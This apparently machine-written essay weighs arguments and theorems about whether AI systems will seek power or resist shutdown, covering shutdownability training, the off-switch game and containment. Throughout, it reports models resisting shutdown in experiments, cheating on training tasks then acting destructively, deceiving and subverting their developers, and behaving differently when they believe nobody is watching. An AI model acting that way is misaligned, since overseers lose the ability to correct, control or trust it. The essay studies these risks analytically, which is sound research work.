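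Simple AI systems have already learned to control resources. OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide and seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, and later to grab a ramp before the seekers could reach it and lock it inside their shelter. Nobody penalised the agents for taking things, so we can't infer from the experiment how a system would behave if it had been trained to leave other people's property alone.

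### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad distinguishes three claims about power, and each needs more support than the one before. We can call them usefulness (power would help many agents achieve their goals), pursuit (many agents will seek power) and catastrophic pursuit (they will seek it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity).

Omohundro's chess robot example is enough to show that power would be useful to an agent. Bostrom goes on to infer that agents would pursue it, but usefulness alone doesn't support that inference. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, yet few try to become billionaires because, as Gallow explains in *Instrumental Divergence*, trying would take a lot of time and probably fail. Whether an agent pursues something depends on how useful it would be, what the agent would have to give up, and how likely the attempt is to succeed.

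A common reply is that acquiring power would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligent system. Gallow objects that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about what the system wants. The objection is only partly right, because the risk of failure and the time an attempt takes also depend on the agent's ability, whatever it wants. Most people who would never spend ten years building a company would still cash a winning lottery ticket. Greater ability therefore makes an agent more likely to pursue power, unless it objects to the means themselves.

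Omohundro's argument that AI systems would pursue resources catastrophically also relied on an assumption he stated in his 2008 talk, that a system acquiring resources has no built-in concern about "who you hurt". That is true of a robot that cares only about chess, but a robot that also cared about people might want more computers and still refuse to steal them. The argument for catastrophe therefore depends mainly on what else AI systems will care about, and showing that resources are useful cannot settle that.

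### Which means are convergent?

Gallow asks how much we could predict about Sia, a superintelligent agent who maximises expected utility, if we knew nothing about her desires. We draw the strength of her desire for each possible outcome at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. If she faces a single choice between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are. So if she can either take over a computer network or leave it alone, and no further choices follow, we have no reason to expect her to take it over.

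More complicated choices do produce some biases, including one towards options that leave less to chance. Suppose Sia has three options. Two lead to certain outcomes, and the third is equally likely to lead to any of four others. If we draw all her desires from the same bell curve, the uncertain option is the best for her about 28 per cent of the time, and each certain one about 36 per cent. The uncertain option averages over four outcomes, and she will probably like some and dislike others, so it is less often the best or the worst. The bias is also limited. Gallow proves that among *n* options with distinct outcomes, each has at least a $1/2^{n-1}$ chance of being chosen, which is 25 per cent when there are three.

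Sia is also biased towards options that leave her more choices later. Suppose someone offers her a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. She should take the first prize only if it is her favourite of the ten, so if each is equally likely to be her favourite, she waits nine times out of ten. For a similar reason, she tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she can keep them and choose between *a* and *b* later, or change them in a way that guarantees she will choose *a*. Since she might care about the change itself, there are three possible results: she keeps her desires and gets *a*, keeps them and gets *b*, or changes them and gets *a*. If each is equally likely to be the one she wants most, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

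Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. Even the bias towards later choices can favour risking death. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with Russian roulette, so a Sia who picks a plan at the start and sticks to it will probably play. In real life, staying alive usually leaves an agent with more choices, so the bias towards later choices will often favour survival, but we have to look at the particular situation to know whether it does.

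A bias toward an outcome can also be real without making that outcome likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either. Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the view that superintelligence will cause an existential catastrophe by default.

This result counts against the view that intelligence alone makes an agent seek power, but it counts less against an argument that makes assumptions about the agent's goals. Hoarding resources would slow Sia down if she wanted only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, but it would help her throughout if she wanted a company to dominate its industry for decades. Developers are likely to want systems that can handle goals like the second, because those are worth a lot of money. Gallow's results also assume that Sia maximises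 expected utility, so critics who reject the power-seeking theorems for making that assumption can't consistently use these results against the informal argument.

### Thorstad's objections to the theorems

Thorstad argues that the theorem of Turner and colleagues is most directly about avoiding shutdown, while the argument for catastrophe needs the claim that an AI system would try to disempower humanity. The theorem can be used to answer people who say they could just turn off a system that was already trying to do this, but it doesn't show that a system would try. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense. They also use "power" in a broad sense, in which an agent whose goal is to save whales gains power whenever it gets into a better position to save them.

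Thorstad also describes a way to get the opposite result from the theorem. Shutdown looks unattractive in the theorem because it is a single state, while staying on leads to many. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which an agent does things like count different sheep. An agent that enters Dreamland can move freely within it but can never leave. If Dreamland has eight states and the rest of the world has two, and we assign ten different rewards to them at random, the highest reward falls in Dreamland eight times out of ten. The same counting that implied agents would resist shutdown now implies that most would choose to enter Dreamland and stay there forever.

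A defender of the theorem could accept this prediction, but it implies that developers could make AI safe by giving every system a Dreamland. The more natural response is that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same. If it values them equally, they count as one state again, and an agent with random goals prefers the outside world two times out of three. But the two states outside might also be much the same to it, and then the chances are even. We can't count the options properly until we know which differences the agent cares about, and we can't learn that from the theorem.

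Dreamland doesn't cause this problem for the informal argument, because that argument starts from a particular goal. A chess robot can't play chess in Dreamland, however many other options it has there, so it has the same reason to stay out as it has to avoid shutdown. The informal argument is therefore an independent reason to expect some systems to resist shutdown, but only those whose goals would suffer from it.

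Thorstad also objects that counting permuted goals doesn't tell us how a given agent will behave. In his example, he can help an old lady in the street, which he values at 1, or he can rob her (−100), blackmail her (−150) or murder her (−500). There are 24 ways to assign those four values to the four actions, and in 18 of them a crime comes out best. Adding more crimes would raise that proportion. But this doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random.

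Training doesn't assign an AI system's values at random either, so we can't treat the proportion as a probability. But the example doesn't show that training will work as well as a good upbringing. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect training to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. That prediction about training needs evidence, as does the opposite prediction.

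In an earlier version of *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) considered a theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) that comes closer to implying catastrophe. They divide the universe into regions and imagine an agent that moves resources between them to get as much value as it can from the whole. Such an agent will drain a region it is indifferent to whenever it can use the resources better elsewhere. If people live in that region, draining it could kill them. But the theorem assumes that the agent is indifferent to what happens in the region, which is the assumption critics dispute.

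Thorstad also complained that these models describe an agent clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand why it shouldn't, and that they leave out what designers will do to prevent it. A defender can answer the first complaint by distinguishing understanding from motivation. A fraudster may understand why fraud is wrong and still commit it. Thorstad accepts that a superintelligent system might lack the motivation to hold back, but wants an argument that it will.

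### Thorstad's case against the informal argument

These faults in the theorems don't show that AI systems won't seek power. Thorstad doesn't claim that they do, and gives separate reasons to doubt the informal argument. Those reasons would need an answer even if every theorem were sound.

He starts by asking how wrong a system's goals would have to be to cause a catastrophe. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would have the wrong goals, but it would be no threat to anyone. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about whether it disempowers humanity, or care even more about something else. Suppose a system counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of 1,000 and each game of chess as a gain of 1. It would still disempower humanity for the sake of 1,001 extra games. A fairly strong concern for humanity is therefore not enough by itself if there is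 no upper limit on how much the system can value its other goals.

A system can acquire the wrong goals through reward mis-specification, in which developers reward a rough stand-in for what they want. One system was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on how high the top of the red brick was, so it learned to stand the red brick on end. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a far worse case to show what a badly specified goal could do, and Thorstad's question to GPT-4o about tumours came from that case.

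The other route is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system does well in training but has learned a goal that causes bad behaviour in other settings. An agent that learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful kept chopping as fast as it could in new environments, until it had destroyed the forest. Developers may not notice such a goal in time, especially if the system has reason to hide it.

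Thorstad replies that the worst examples involve either very simple systems or machines that take instructions absurdly literally. Language models understand what people mean. GPT-4o, as we saw, refused to give everyone tumours, and it also rejected hoarding keys instead of opening chests. He expects misgeneralisation to become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations, and says no known example comes close to what a catastrophe would require.

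He seems right about Russell's story, at least as a story about a misunderstood request. Developers no longer have to write every goal as a formula, and a current language model is unlikely to interpret a request for a cancer cure as a request for tumours. But developers still have to reward something during training, and a model can understand an instruction perfectly and still learn to do whatever earns the reward. We can't tell from GPT-4o's answers whether that has happened, since it gave up nothing by refusing.

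In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes an experiment that tests this part of the case more directly. Anthropic researchers told a version of Claude, the company's AI model, not to cheat on its training tasks, then trained it in environments where it could. It cheated, and afterwards it behaved destructively in other ways. Amodei's interpretation is that the model concluded it was a bad person and acted accordingly. Whether or not he is right, the model disobeyed a clear instruction, and its bad behaviour spread beyond the tasks where cheating was rewarded.

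This counts against Thorstad's suggestion that serious misgeneralisation is mostly a problem for simple systems. It doesn't refute his claim about degree, because destructive behaviour in an experiment is very far from disempowering humanity. Anthropic also found that cheating no longer led to the other bad behaviour when researchers told the model that cheating was welcome because it would help them understand the training environments better. Thorstad had asked whether the threats in risk arguments would survive an easy technical fix. This one did not, though the researchers had to find the problem before they could fix it.

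### Amodei's more moderate argument

In the same essay, from January 2026, Amodei rejects the general theoretical case for power-seeking. As he describes it, the argument is that developers will train AI systems on many different tasks, gaining power helps with nearly all of them, and so the systems will learn to seek power everywhere. He says people who find this conclusive are mistaking a vague argument about incentives for "definitive proof". He adds that, in his experience of building AI systems, neat predictions about how they will generalise are often wrong.

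In particular, he thinks the argument wrongly assumes that a model pursues a single narrow goal by whatever means work best. Anthropic's researchers have found models to be much more complicated. A model first learns from a huge amount of human writing and picks up many humanlike characters and motives from it. Later training seems mostly to select among these. It can also teach the model how to go about a task, so that the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

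Defenders of the older argument can reply that power is useful whatever a model's personality, and that we can learn little from today's systems about systems strong enough to take power. This reply supports the claim that power is useful well, but it gives weaker support to the claim that AI systems will pursue it. A coding model might recognise that it could finish a program faster with stolen computers and still just write the program, because it was trained to. Much depends on whether future systems will mostly follow such habits or search for whatever plan works. Developers can't train habits for every step of a task that nobody yet knows how to do, so the hardest tasks may require more searching. Training could still teach a system to exclude some plans from its search, but the system would have to exclude them reliably, even when they would work best.

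Amodei proposes what he calls a "more moderate and more robust version" of the pessimistic view. AI models already behave in many strange, unintended ways. On this view, some of this behaviour will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive, at first on a small scale. As models become more capable, a few such failures could threaten humanity. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that people deserve to die because they eat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat everyone else. It might also have a power-hungry character, like a person who enjoys being an evil mastermind.

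This version doesn't rely on Thorstad's ladder. A system that thinks it is in a video game could do terrible damage even if power were useless for most goals, so no result about instrumental convergence could refute the argument. But the argument also supports a much weaker conclusion. Amodei claims only that such a failure is a real risk, and says that misalignment is neither inevitable nor even probable from first principles. To estimate the risk, we would need to know how often these failures occur, how severe they are and how many of them developers catch.

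He also explains why testing may not answer those questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested. Another model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings to make it believe that nobody was evaluating it. A model's good behaviour in a test, like GPT-4o's good answers to Thorstad, may therefore be partly a response to being tested.

### What AI systems have done

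Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence found no convincing real-world example of an AI system seeking power. Laboratory tests have since added some evidence. According to Amodei, leading models from several companies have sometimes tried to prevent their own shutdown in such tests. In another experiment, Anthropic gave Claude training data suggesting that the company was evil, and Claude responded to its employees' instructions with deception and subversion. Resisting shutdown is a limited kind of power-seeking. Claude's deception is closer to Amodei's moderate argument than to Omohundro's chess robot, because Claude was acting on a belief about whom it should undermine.

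Critics object that experiments like these entrap the model by putting it in a situation where bad behaviour is the logical response. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers might recognise only afterwards. He points out that the experiment on cheating used Anthropic's real training environments. This is a good reason to take the behaviour seriously, but we can't infer from it how often a model would behave this way in ordinary use.

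Harm outside the laboratory would be harder to dismiss as artificial, but it could still be hard to interpret. For example, testers might tell a model it is in a simulation and ask it to break into a computer network, but connect it to a real company's network by mistake. If the model broke in, it would have gained unauthorized access to complete its task, but the task was to break in, so we would learn little about what the model would do while managing a budget. We also wouldn't learn whether it would knowingly harm a real company, unless it had seen good evidence that the network was real and carried on anyway.

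Good behaviour can be just as ambiguous. A system may leave people in control only because it is too weak to disempower them, so its record would be limited evidence of how a far more capable system would behave.

The evidence therefore strongly supports the claim that power is useful to AI systems, and it shows that they pursue power in some circumstances, but it does not show that they would pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Better evidence for that last claim would be a system that understood its surroundings were real and kept extending its control after its task no longer required it, or fought people's attempts to take control back. Equally valuable evidence against it could come from capable systems that repeatedly passed up easy opportunities to gain power when they had no reason to think anyone was watching.

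## How to tell whether an argument needed its theorem

Many people would expect to be able to switch off an AI system that started to gain power. Researchers have cited theorems both for and against that expectation, and in each case a critic can point to an assumption that real systems don't meet. This objection weakens some of the arguments much more than others.

### Building an agent that accepts shutdown

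In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to specify a useful agent that people could shut down, and they called such an agent "corrigible". *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) lists their requirements. The agent should tolerate or help with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it should not deceive them. It should also tend to repair safety measures, such as the shutdown button, if they break, and to stay correctable as it changes. Yudkowsky later cited the failure of Soares and colleagues to find a formula when he claimed that accepting correction is "anti-natural" for an agent that reasons about consequences.

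A theorem that Thornley published in 2024 illustrates the difficulty. An agent has a shutdown button that somebody may press. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the pressing, or press the button itself. Under some fairly standard assumptions about how the agent chooses, it will reliably prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed, and it will press the button if it prefers what it expects to get with it pressed.

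We therefore want an agent with no preference between staying on and shutting down, but an agent with complete preferences can lack a preference only by being exactly indifferent. Suppose it scores both options at 10. If a new order for paperclips raises the score for staying on to 10.01, the agent will try to keep anyone from pressing the shutdown button. If a machine breaks and that score falls to 9.99, the agent will press the button itself. Stuart Armstrong proposed a correcting term that would keep the two scores equal whatever happened, and Soares and colleagues studied a similar idea but did not find a version that met all their requirements.

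A preferential gap is less fragile. For example, an extra dollar did not settle the choice for the owner of the Fabergé egg. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens to the agent before shutdown. A POST agent might prefer making ten paperclips before a noon shutdown to making five. But it has no preference between any trajectory that ends at noon and any that ends at midnight, however many paperclips it could make by midnight. Thornley proves that a POST agent that meets some other conditions will be neutral, meaning that it never gives up anything it values to make one shutdown time more likely and another less likely.

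To train such an agent, researchers give it the same choice many times. They reward it for doing well given the lifetime it chose, but reduce the reward each time it repeats a lifetime. In a simplified version, each repeat multiplies the reward by 0.9. An agent that chooses the long lifetime four times earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44, while one that chooses each lifetime twice earns 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 3.8. The agent can't tell the rounds apart, so it can't alternate between lifetimes, and it does best by choosing at random.

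### What the experiments have found

*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley and colleagues, 2025) first tried this on simple agents moving around a grid. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended it to neural networks and language models. The networks collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. In grids they hadn't seen before, they chose between lifetimes fairly randomly and collected about 74 per cent of the coin value available in the lifetime they chose. Conventionally trained networks collected 64 to 67 per cent and always chose the same lifetime in a given grid.

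The results for language models are more mixed. In April 2026, Cullen and colleagues reported near-perfect neutrality, but they later found that the order of the options had partly produced their results. In October, they published new experiments on four open models of 8 to 20 billion parameters in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. After training, all four chose fairly randomly between lifetimes and still almost always picked the better piece of work for the lifetime they chose.

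The harder test was whether the models would be neutral in situations unlike their training. In one question, a model is summarising a legal case. It has a 65 per cent chance of being shut down early, with a summary that scores 3, and a 35 per cent chance of being shut down late, with one that scores 9, so the average is 5.1. The model could instead spend time on a script that cuts the chance of an early shutdown to 25 per cent, but the summary would then score only 1 if shutdown came early and 7 if it came late. That raises the average to 5.5, so a model that maximises its expected score writes the script. A neutral model doesn't, because the script lowers the score whether shutdown comes early or late.

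After conventional training, Qwen3-14B gave something up to influence its shutdown in 87 per cent of its answers to questions like this. The new training reduced this to 68 per cent. The rate fell by a similar amount in two of the other models, but only from 98 to 93 per cent in Gemma 4 12B. The reductions were larger when influencing shutdown brought only a small gain. The models still almost always influenced shutdown when this improved their work, and rarely did when it lowered their average score, so they had not simply become more random.

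The training pushed the models toward neutrality, but on the main test they still gave something up to influence shutdown at least about two thirds of the time. They were also answering questions about hypothetical shutdowns, a setting much easier to study than an agent working on a long task with real control over its own computer. These results show that researchers can train the kind of preference Thornley describes to some extent, but they don't yet show that it would keep a powerful system from resisting shutdown.

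### Objections to the proposal

Thorstad argues that neutral agents would perform badly. In one of his examples, an agent has two steps to collect coins and can press a button to gain three more steps. A conventional agent presses it and collects more coins, but a POST agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Thorstad compares the POST agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes, which is that you'll be better off having kept the money whether or not you go to jail. That argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

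That drawback is real when the agent can choose exactly how long it will run, but outside such puzzles it usually can't. Every action leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one, so a neutral agent would look for the action that works best at each possible shutdown time rather than choose its lifetime at random. Thornley argues that an agent like this can still be useful, and Cullen and colleagues plan to test the claim. Neutrality would still reduce performance somewhat, as in the legal example, where it lowers the average score from 5.5 to 5.1. People might consider that reduction acceptable in exchange for a system they can switch off.

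Kosoy had a different reason for doubt. She asked whether anyone could define an ideal learning agent with incomplete preferences, and whether the mathematical guarantees for ordinary learning agents would apply to it. She also asked whether any new agent it built would also have incomplete preferences.

In a reply published with *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, one of the researchers concedes that POST alone doesn't guarantee a good answer to that last question. If creating other agents looked worthwhile at every possible shutdown time, a POST agent would create them. But the researcher argues that the easiest way to make a new agent is to copy oneself, and that a copy would be neutral too. Making a capable agent without the gap would take a training process that people could watch for, and a neutral agent would not give anything up to hide that process in order to delay its own shutdown.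 These are reasons for some optimism, but none is a proof, and Kosoy's first two questions remain open.

### Which claim about shutdown needed completeness?

The claim that nobody *can* build a capable agent that accepts shutdown depended on completeness. The claim covers every possible design, but the theorems behind it apply only to agents with complete preferences. They don't exclude some designs with incomplete preferences, and researchers have started to test one of these.

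The claim that an AI system might resist shutdown if nobody trains it not to has support besides the theorem. Omohundro's chess robot will resist as long as it prefers a long life with more chess to a short one with less. A POST agent has no preferences between lives of different lengths, but Cullen and colleagues provide some evidence that ordinary systems have them. Their conventionally trained agents, unlike their POST agents, consistently favoured particular lifetimes.

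There is also direct evidence from an experiment Thorstad describes. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and kept answering problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2 per cent.

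Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely when the instructions explained how to comply. Thorstad infers that much of the resistance came from unclear requests. That seems a fair reading of this experiment, and he is also right that no catastrophe was at stake in it. But the experiment shows that a model can work around a shutdown to finish its task, even when no one has given it a reason to value survival. That finding does not depend on whether the models' preferences were complete.

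### Containing a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no program could reliably tell whether a superintelligent system would harm people. They relied on a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936. Some programs eventually halt and others run forever, and Turing showed that no single program can correctly decide which will happen for every program and every input. The argument that this rules out a perfect harm-checker goes roughly as follows:

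1. Suppose we had a checker that could take any program and say correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program *P*, and write a new program that works through *P*'s calculation without acting on the results. If the calculation ever finishes, the new program does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if and only if *P* halts.
4. By giving the new program to the checker, we could find out whether *P* halts. We could do this for every *P*, which Turing proved to be impossible.

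A critic could correctly object that Turing's theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with finite memory has a finite number of states, so a checker could run it until it either halts or returns to an earlier state, after which it will repeat itself forever. But that does not make checking AI systems practical. A computer with only 1,000 bits of memory has $2^{1000}$ possible states, or about $10^{301}$, and no checker could work through that many.

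The theorem also allows engineers to run only the programs they have proved safe, and to reject or rewrite the rest. This policy will reject some harmless programs, but it doesn't contradict Turing, because engineers don't have to determine whether every program is safe.

Crashes show how much this can achieve. If we replace the harmful act with a crash, the argument above proves that no checker can decide for every program whether it will crash. Yet Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with a company called Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Proofs like these used to take years of expert work.

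EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the scope of Claude's no-crash proofs. Fuzz tests run a library on many generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash, but they can try only some of the possible inputs. Claude's proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes for 239 of these test programs. The proofs assume a mathematical model of the processor and operating system, so they don't rule out hardware faults or differences between the model and a real machine.

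None of this shows that anyone could contain a superintelligence. There are two good reasons to expect containment to be hard in practice, and neither depends on Turing's theorem. First, a programmer can define a crash exactly, but nobody has an exact definition of harm to people, because harm may depend on how they respond to something the system tells them. Second, programmers write libraries in steps that a proof can follow, while a neural network's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody chose individually.

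Alfonseca and colleagues needed the theorem to show that a perfect general checker is impossible, which is true for machines with unlimited memory. The claim that people will struggle to contain a particular system doesn't need the theorem and gains little support from it, because a proof that no method works on every program is very weak evidence about whether some method will work on that system.

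### The off-switch game

People can make the same mistake with a reassuring argument. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed the off-switch game, a model in which a robot tries to do what a person wants but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act, do nothing, or propose an action and let the person decide. They proved that if the person decides rationally, the robot never expects to do better by acting without asking. Stuart Russell considered this an important step towards "provably beneficial" AI.

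Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, explains the result with Russell's example of Rob, an assistant who could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value to her from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice wants the hotel, and it is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

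The proof assumes that Rob maximises expected utility, is certain to update his beliefs by the rules of probability, and learns what Alice really wants from her answer. Neth doubts all three. People might want AI systems to be especially careful about worst cases, and agents like that sometimes prefer to avoid information because it could mislead them. Updating perfectly can take an impractical amount of computation, and a sensible agent should allow for the possibility that it will update incorrectly.

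The third assumption is the easiest to test with numbers. Suppose Rob is more confident, and thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is now worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If Alice's answer is wrong with probability ε, because Rob mishears her or she doesn't know her own mind, asking is worth

$$0.9(1-\varepsilon)\times 45 + 0.1\,\varepsilon\times(-5) = 40.5 - 41\varepsilon$$

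This falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent, and Rob then does better by booking without asking. We can do the same calculation for Russell's original range and for an even more confident Rob:

| Rob's range for the value of the booking | Book without asking | Ask, if answers are always right | Error rate above which Rob stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
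| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

The guarantee fails if answers can ever be wrong, because however rare the errors are, a sufficiently confident Rob will stop asking. But the idea behind the theorem, that an assistant unsure of your wishes has a reason to ask, still largely holds. When Rob is really unsure, he keeps asking even if nearly a third of the answers are wrong.

Neth accepts that Rob might still defer most of the time, but doesn't find this very comforting, because a single failure could be irreversible and people often send misleading signals about what they want. The theorem was also supposed to mean that developers didn't have to give Rob exactly the right goals. If Rob's deference depends on his initial beliefs about Alice, developers have to get those beliefs right instead, which may be just as difficult.

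These are good objections to a guarantee, but they don't show that AI systems will resist shutdown. Rob books the hotel because he thinks Alice would like it, and he has no wish to stay switched on for its own sake. Anyone arguing that he would disable his off switch would need a further reason, such as evidence that he is confident in his plans and mistaken about them.

Thorstad uses the informal version of this idea in reply to Thornley's theorem about the shutdown button. He argues that if people urgently ask an AI system to shut down, it has learned that carrying on may be disastrous. A system that cares about avoiding disaster would then have a reason to comply, even if it had wanted to stay on before. He compares the system to his dog, who would like to eat food found in the street but drops it when told to. Neth's numbers show where this could go wrong, since a system that is very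 sure of its plan may treat the request as a mistake. A system that doesn't care what people want also has no reason of this kind to comply.

### Questions to ask about an argument

The most direct way to tell whether an argument needed its theorem is to restate the argument without it. Thorstad does something close to this with Krakovna and Kramar's theorem about trained agents, which assumes that all goals compatible with an agent's training are equally likely. He objects that someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if they have never seen one. Without the theorem, we would still have a more modest worry that ordinary training includes few shutdown requests and few potential catastrophes, so we know less about how a system would behave in those situations. Thorstad accepts this worry but points out that the theorem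 does not support it.

Restating an argument can also show how much it leaves out. Thorstad restates the claim that self-preservation is useful for most goals, and finds that a defender would also have to explain why an existential catastrophe wouldn't frustrate a system's goals, as it would if the system cared about people.

Another clue is whether the argument came before the theorem. Omohundro's argument about the chess robot did, but his prediction that machines would maximise expected utility did not. The order shows only what people relied on at the time. An older argument may still be bad, and a claim that began with a theorem may have gained better support since.

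The wording of the conclusion is often more revealing. A conclusion that uses words like "cannot", "always" or "provably" usually needs a theorem, because examples can't establish it. A claim that something tends to happen can rest on examples and ordinary reasoning, and it can be true despite some exceptions. In all three cases, the failed hypothesis mainly undermined the stronger wording. We then have to ask whether the weaker claim is enough for the purpose. A tendency among AI systems to resist shutdown could justify a good deal of caution even if many don't resist, but knowing that they tend to defer may not justify giving one of them control over something irreversible, such as the climate plan in Russell's example that permanently turns the sky orange.

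Finally, the other reasons for the conclusion may depend on the same hypothesis that failed. Someone who gives up a theorem because real agents might have incomplete preferences can't simply replace it with Tarsney's results, which assume expected utility and therefore completeness. They could try to defend completeness with a money pump argument, but that argument works only if the agent ignores options it has already turned down. The experiment with the maths problems is a better replacement because it records what models did without assuming anything about whether their preferences are complete.

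### How far belief should move

We can work out how much difference a failed theorem makes by expressing belief as odds. Odds of 1 to 3 for a claim mean a probability of 25 per cent. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. All the numbers below are invented to illustrate the method.

Suppose someone starts at 1 to 3 on the claim that a certain kind of AI system will resist shutdown. They hear an informal argument that they consider worth a factor of 2, then a theorem that they consider worth a factor of 3:

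$$\frac{1}{3}\times 2\times 3 = 2$$

Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of 67 per cent. Then they learn that the theorem doesn't apply to systems of this kind:

| What the person still accepts | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Informal argument and theorem | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Informal argument only | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| Neither | 1 to 3 | 25% |

Losing the theorem should lower this person's estimate by 27 percentage points, to 40 per cent. They now think the claim is more likely false than true, but they have no reason to go below 40 per cent unless they also find a fault in the informal argument. Rejecting both the theorem and the informal argument would only return them to 25 per cent, where they started. To go lower, they need evidence against the claim, such as an experiment in which capable systems accept shutdown when resisting would be easy and useful. If that result were twice as likely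 if the claim is false as if it is true, it would lower their estimate from 40 to 25 per cent, or from 25 to 14.

The theorem may also keep part of its value if its hypotheses are nearly true and the person can show that its conclusion weakens only gradually. They might then reduce its factor from 3 to 1.5 instead of to 1, which would leave them at even odds.

Multiplying the factors assumes that the informal argument and the theorem are separate pieces of evidence. If the informal argument implicitly relied on the same false hypothesis, the person should reduce its factor too. If that factor fell from 2 to 1.2, for example, they would end up at 29 per cent instead of 40.

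For a very strong claim with no other support, the fall can be much larger. Suppose someone gives odds of 1 to 99 that no possible design can have some property, then sees a proof that they think multiplies those odds by 1,000. Their probability rises from 1 to 91 per cent. If the proof turns out to cover only some designs, and they have no other reason for the claim, they should go back to 1 per cent. The 90-point drop is justified because nearly all of their confidence came from the theorem.

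A failed search for a proof can also be mild evidence against a claim. Suppose that if the claim about shutdown were true, researchers would have had a one in five chance of finding a theorem that applies to real systems by now, and that if it were false they would have had no chance. Their failure is then 80 per cent likely if the claim is true and certain if it is false, which gives a factor of 0.8. Someone who had already dropped the theorem would go from 40 to 35 per cent:

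$$\frac{2}{3}\times 0.8 = \frac{1.6}{3}, \qquad \frac{1.6}{1.6+3}\approx 0.35$$

The size of this effect depends on how likely the search was to succeed. If researchers had only a 1 per cent chance of finding a theorem even if the claim were true, their failure would hardly matter. If they had an 80 per cent chance, failing would reduce the claim's probability from 40 to 12 per cent. Claims about trained systems are probably closer to the first case, because these systems are hard to describe mathematically, and researchers can fail to prove even quite obvious truths about them.

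The same arithmetic applies to reassuring theorems. Suppose someone puts the chance of resistance at 40 per cent, then reads about the off-switch game and halves the odds, which lowers the chance to 25 per cent. If Neth convinces them that the theorem doesn't apply, they should return to 40 per cent. To go higher, they would need a reason to think that the system will resist.
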